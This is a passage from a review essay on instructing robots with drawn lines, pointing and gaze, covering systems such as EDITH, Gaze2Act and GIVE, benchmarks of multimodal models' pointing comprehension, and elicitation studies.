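The result from Yang and colleagues is the most recent, but AnyUser chooses an action for each piece of a drawn line, so removing the drawing removed the input the rest of the system depended on. A note such as "wipe countertop avoiding plant" was never meant to describe a route. None of the three experiments let people explain a task fully in their own words to a model that could ask questions. An experiment comparing such explanations with sketches would have to use the same tasks for both, measure the time taken and count the misunderstandings. Until someone runs it, these results cannot refute the claim that words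 are enough.

One good reason to still doubt the claim is that distances are hard to put into words, which Sundaresan and colleagues illustrate with laying a table. A follow-up question from the model about how far the fork should be from the plate can't produce a more exact answer than the person is able to give.

Yang and colleagues described the wiping task in their user study as "Wipe this section of the table, avoiding the cup." A language model could avoid the cup without a drawing, but the speaker has to show which section to wipe because it has no name. Drawing took participants about a minute, far longer than saying the sentence, so speed is a poor argument for it. Words will probably replace drawings where people can name what they mean, and drawings will remain useful for boundaries, distances and unnamed places. Even if a model draws the first version of a plan, a person who wants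 the robot to go a little further to the left may find it easier to drag the line than to describe the change.

### A line around a flowerbed

Suppose a robot has to carry compost across a garden, and the owner draws a path around a flowerbed on a photograph of the garden. Like a push on the robot's arm, the line may apply only to this delivery.

The same line could also be evidence that the flowers matter to her. A robot that drew this conclusion would plan its own route around the bed tomorrow, and around the pots on the terrace too. But she may have been avoiding the wet soil beside the bed, or a hose lying there, in which case the robot would make pointless detours for months.

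None of these systems is built to reach the second conclusion. RT-Trajectory and AnyUser use a line for one task and learn nothing from it about the next. RT-Sketch does the same with a picture of the result. Sketch-to-Skill learns from drawings, but only how to perform a particular task. Action-Sketcher draws its own lines to carry out an instruction.

CrossInstruct comes closest, because it applies a marked-up example to a new scene. In the cup task, it inferred from one example that each cup belonged on the plate of the same colour. If an example showed a path around flowers, o3 might well infer that the robot should avoid flowers elsewhere. Barron and colleagues did not test such a case, and the inference would rest as much on what o3 has learned about people and gardens in general as on the line the owner drew.

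Today's robots may not even follow the line closely enough to protect the flowers. For floor mopping, Yang and colleagues counted a path as strictly followed if the robot stayed within 25 cm of the drawn line. By that standard, a robot could drive 20 cm into the flowerbed and still count as strictly following the line. Gu and colleagues' policy follows a line as best it can, and they leave for future work a way for users to mark places, such as those near fragile objects, where the robot must follow it more strictly.

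A robot that applied Jeon and colleagues' formula to the owner's lines could reach the second conclusion, if the straight route was open to her. Over several weeks, it might notice that her lines bend around beds in bloom but cross the same beds in winter. That would suggest she is protecting the flowers rather than the soil, but not whether she cares about this bed or about living things in general. Asking her would be much quicker. "Never drive over flowers" takes her a second to say and applies to gardens she hasn't photographed. She might still draw a line to show how much room to leave.

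## Pointing and gaze read by large multimodal models, 2024 to 2026

Drawing on a photograph requires a screen, but a person can point at a laptop with a bare hand or look at it. For decades, most software that responded to hand movements recognised only gestures from a fixed list, and designers had to choose a gesture for each command. One way to choose is an elicitation study, in which researchers describe a command, such as deleting a picture, and ask people to propose a gesture for it. Designers can then adopt the most popular proposals, because new users are likely to guess them.

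The agreement rate is the share of all pairs of participants who proposed the same gesture. Suppose that 10 of 20 people want to delete a picture by crossing it out, 6 by throwing it away and 4 by pushing it aside. Twenty people form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the three groups contain 45, 15 and 6 matching pairs:

agreement rate = (45 + 15 + 6) ÷ 190 = 66 ÷ 190 ≈ 0.35

If the other ten people had each proposed a different gesture, the rate would fall to 45 ÷ 190, or 0.24, although ten people would still have proposed crossing out. In both cases, half the participants would have to learn a gesture they had not proposed.

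In *Eliciting Multimodal Approaches for Machine Learning-assisted Photobook Creation*, Bittner, Barz and Sonntag (2025) of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) asked 14 people how they would like to direct a machine learning system that helps them make a photobook. Participants could propose several kinds of input for each of 14 commands, such as replacing a picture or making a caption funnier. The researchers ruled out mouse and keyboard and told participants to assume the system would understand them perfectly.

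People proposed speech most often, especially for captions, followed by touch, which they preferred for moving and resizing things. In the first round, no command received more than two proposals for a mid-air gesture. Ten of the 14 participants had never used such gestures, and ten had never used eye tracking. The researchers then showed them videos of each kind of input and repeated the questions. This time, mid-air gestures received six proposals for moving an element and six for resizing a picture. Most of these gestures were familiar from touchscreens, such as spreading two fingers to enlarge a picture. Eye tracking became a common proposal for only two commands.

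People's proposals therefore depend heavily on what they have used before. A list based on the first round would have contained no mid-air gestures. The photobook was also a mock-up that did not respond, so the study can't show what people would do after a real system misunderstood them.

Large multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, can work without a fixed list of gestures. They have learned from huge collections of pictures and text, and can often describe a gesture that nobody programmed them to recognise. Fixed lists are still useful where gestures have agreed meanings. In *SignVLA*, Bai, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise signs for letters and commands. Their system converts these signs into text for a vision-language-action model.

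### Following the wearer's view

The robot system of Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EDITH*, uses smart glasses to see what its user sees. It works as follows:

1. The glasses stream the wearer's view, the point she is looking at and her speech.
2. At regular intervals, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general vision-language model from Google, receives the latest stretch as a video clip. A marker shows where she looked, and captions show what she said and when.
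3. Gemini lists the subtasks she has asked for, or returns an empty list if there are none. Each subtask consists of a written instruction and the video frame in which her gesture or glance is clearest.
4. The subtasks wait in a queue. A vision-language-action model called π0.5 takes the first one and controls the robot's two arms. It also estimates the probability that the subtask is finished, and moves on to the next one when this exceeds 0.8.

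The division lets Gemini keep checking for new requests while the arms move. Lee and colleagues trained only π0.5, with 80 to 120 demonstrations of each task. They made the instruction vague in a third of the training examples and removed the frame in another third, so the model would learn to use both the instruction and the frame.

Four people tested the system, each making 12 attempts at each of three tasks. Two of them had also helped to record the training data. In the first task, the wearer pointed at three of six muffins and asked for "this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin". In the second, the wearer pointed out which two of five tumblers should go into which basket. In the third, the wearer was assembling a stand and glanced at the screwdriver or metal part needed next.

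EDITH completed 48.6% of attempts in full and 75.9% of subtasks. The gap is not surprising, since a robot that serves each muffin correctly 80% of the time will serve all three correctly only about half the time. Two systems that used only the spoken words succeeded in fewer than 7% of attempts on average. This comparison shows little more than that the words were incomplete, because nobody could follow "this muffin" without seeing the hand.

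A better comparison is with a robot that received a full description, such as the flavour of each muffin, and succeeded in 38.9% of attempts. Lee and colleagues explain that some objects, such as the metal parts, differed only slightly in size. A person with a ruler could follow "the 5 cm part", so the low score reflects the robot's limited ability to use the description. This robot also worked without separate subtasks, which may account for some of EDITH's advantage of about 10 percentage points.

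The position of the camera mattered more. From the wearer's viewpoint, her finger lines up with the muffin, but from the robot's side of the table it may seem to point at any of several muffins. When Lee and colleagues used the robot's view instead of the wearer's, success in the muffin task fell by 41.7 percentage points. It fell just as much when they removed the selected frames and kept only Gemini's written instructions, partly because Gemini sometimes described the wrong muffin.

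### Choosing a target by looking

The system presented by Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2Act*, lets the wearer decide when her gaze counts. When she says a keyword, software cuts out the object she is looking at from the glasses' picture. It then has to find the same object in the picture from the robot's camera. A vision model describes the appearance of each object as a list of numbers, and the software compares the lists:

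similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of a and b as vectors. If the chosen cup has the list (2, 1), a cup with (4, 2) has a similarity of 1 and a cup with (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.8, so the software selects the first. Real lists contain many more numbers. The software then makes a second comparison within the selected object to find the part she was looking at, such as the handle of a hammer.

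The software outlines the object in the robot's picture and, if a particular part of the object matters, adds a bright patch on that part. It also sends the location directly to the network that produces the robot's movements. The software tracks the object until the wearer says the keyword again, so she can look away.

Zuo and colleagues tested a humanoid robot on 15 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The competing methods received the most specific description available. Two of them used it to find and mark the target in the picture, and the table includes the one with the higher averages.

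| Tasks | Words only | Words used to mark the target | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an object (10 tasks) | 24.2% | 46.4% | 89.0% |
| Choosing part of an object (5 tasks) | 21.2% | 31.6% | 72.4% |
| All 15 tasks | 23.2% | 41.5% | 83.5% |

This is stronger evidence for gaze than EDITH's main comparison, because the competing methods were given the person's request in words. The one exception was with familiar cups, where the method that marked the target from words succeeded in 94% of attempts, against 92% for gaze, although Zuo and colleagues write that gaze was better at selecting objects in every case. The cup result fits the argument that words are enough when a robot can reliably connect them to objects.

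Matching by appearance could also be a weakness when objects look the same. The similar objects in these tests differed enough for the researchers to describe each one. Two identical cups would have almost identical lists, so the software might choose the wrong one. Yet a glance should be most useful in such cases, where words can't distinguish the objects.

The robot also struggled when the wearer changed her mind. In 30 attempts, she selected a different cup after the robot had started moving, and the robot gave her the new cup in 14. With the two methods that marked the target from words, it did so in 4 and 5. Zuo and colleagues list other likely causes of failure, such as rapid head movements, hidden objects and large differences between the two camera views.

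### Tests of general models

Two sets of questions test whether models understand pointing without involving a robot, using pictures and videos from smart glasses. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated scenes with photographs that eight volunteers took in places such as shops, flats and zoos. A hand points at something, and the question might be what the object is, whether it is edible or what is written on it.

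| | Simulated scenes | Real photographs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on simulated pointing | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score of the models without extra training. Training on simulated hands helped Qwen, a smaller open model, much more in simulated scenes than in real photographs, where Qwen only caught up with Gemini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

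Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from two models. Most often, the model had chosen an object close to the fingertip or had ignored the hand and picked something conspicuous. In one photograph, a person pointed at a white jacket, but the finger appeared closer to a brown one, and both models chose the brown one. In the simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate when the question included "the object I am pointing at" than when it used only "this". A model that had properly connected the phrase with the finger should have been at least as accurate on the explicit question.

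In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos in which people sometimes pointed at several things in turn. GPT-5 correctly answered 75.6% of questions about what an object was, but only 53.6% of those about the order of several gestures. Choi and colleagues conclude that following a sequence requires different abilities from identifying an object. But not every model found sequences harder. InternVL3-78B, the largest model they tested from another family, scored 71.4% on both kinds of question.

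### When pointing is imprecise

A finger pointing 5 degrees off target misses by about 4 cm at half a metre and 26 cm at three metres. On a crowded table, either error could be enough to select the wrong object.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GIVE*, make the direction of the finger easier for a robot to use by drawing a line from it. Software estimates where the finger's base, middle joint and tip are in the camera picture, then stretches the finger by a factor K:

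stretched middle joint = base + K × (middle joint − base)

stretched tip = stretched middle joint + K × (tip − middle joint)

Suppose K is 10 and the three points are at (100, 100), (104, 98) and (107, 96), measured in pixels. The line then passes through (140, 80) and ends at (170, 60). If the software misplaces the tip by one pixel, the end of the line is off by ten. The line therefore makes the finger's direction easier to see but no more accurate.

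A π0.5 robot given the line and a written description of the gesture moved towards the right object in 26 of 30 attempts with a peach, a mango and a carrot. Without these aids it did so in 14 of 30, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. It completed the whole handover in 24 attempts with the aids and in none without them.

Researchers disagree about whether drawing on the picture is the best way to supply this information. Liu and colleagues found that drawing worked better than giving their model the hand's position as an extra input. Choi and colleagues found the reverse. Their model identified 70.2% of objects correctly with an arrow drawn from the fingertip, and 75.0% with an extra input calculated from 21 points on the hand. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Choi and colleagues had about 18,000 questions to teach their model to use the extra input, while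 Liu and colleagues had 270 demonstrations.

Pointing can also be combined with speech, as in Put-That-There, so that saying "the mug" rules out a plate next to it. But Liu and colleagues left object names out of the descriptions a vision-language model wrote for their robot, because the model sometimes misidentified objects and a name could not distinguish two that looked the same.

### When a look or movement is not a request

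People look at many things they don't want. Someone choosing one of six muffins may look at all of them, and someone assembling a stand looks mostly at the stand. People also move their hands for reasons other than pointing, such as reaching for a cup or talking to a friend.

Lee and colleagues tested a gaze rule, adapted from an earlier system, that resembles Bolt's use of the word "there". It selected the object the wearer was looking at while she said a word such as "this". The rule often failed when she asked for several muffins in a row, because people tend to look at a thing before they refer to it. By the time she said "this", her eyes had often moved to the next muffin.

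EDITH instead has Gemini judge from the whole clip which glances and gestures were requests. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the wearer check a text message between requests for muffins. The older rule's success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5%, while EDITH did slightly better than without the distraction. Checking the phone may even have helped EDITH by spacing out the requests, since Gemini tended to choose the wrong frame when they came in quick succession. The phone was also easy to ignore because the robot had no reason to fetch it, so a harder test would be a wearer who admires one muffin while asking for another.

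Gaze2Act's wearer can look around freely until she says a keyword, but someone who can't speak would need another trigger, such as a switch. The robot in *GIVE* waits until a hand gesture has been stable for one second before using a vision-language model to interpret it. The pause filters out brief movements, though a hand resting on the table can also be still for a second. After picking up an object, such as a peach, the robot waits until the person holds out an open palm so that it doesn't drop the object before she is ready.

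### Gestures in other cultures

A robot could detect a gesture perfectly and still misunderstand what it means or refers to, because gestures vary between communities. A nod means "yes" in most of Europe but has traditionally meant "no" in Bulgaria, and people in some communities often point with their lips or chin instead of a finger.

Researchers have mostly varied how hands look rather than how people point. Li and colleagues used 42 hand-and-arm models in their simulated scenes, with different skin tones, sleeves, and left or right hands, but all of them pointed with the index finger. Liu and colleagues report that their method worked for new participants with varying physical characteristics, but this doesn't show whether it works across different pointing conventions. The EDITH experiments included only four people, too few to reveal much about cultural differences.

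Developers can adapt a fixed list of gestures by repeating the elicitation study in each place, but they may not know which convention a general model has learned or whether it will apply the same one in every context. They could ask new users to show and explain a few gestures, then give the model these examples with each video clip. Glasses that track gaze might also help people who don't point with a finger, since they usually look at what they are pointing out.

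### One request at a time

Five of the 14 people in the photobook study wanted the system to learn their preferences, which none of the robots described here does. EDITH removes each finished subtask from its queue, and Gaze2Act keeps a target only until the next keyword. The robot in *GIVE* stores its description of a gesture until it moves from picking up the object to handing it over. These systems learned in training how people point and look in general, but they used each person's signals only as instructions for the current task.

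A record of such instructions could still show what a person prefers. If someone points at the strawberry muffin every morning when a cherry one is next to it, a system using Jeon and colleagues' formula could infer that she prefers strawberry. Gaze could make this inference more reliable by showing which muffins she noticed. If she never looked at the cherry muffin, the system shouldn't count it as rejected.

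Collecting this evidence would mean recording what she looks at all day, including other people who have not consented. Her pointing, like a push or a drawn line, would not show why she chose a muffin without eggs. She might prefer the taste, have an allergy or object to how farmers keep hens.
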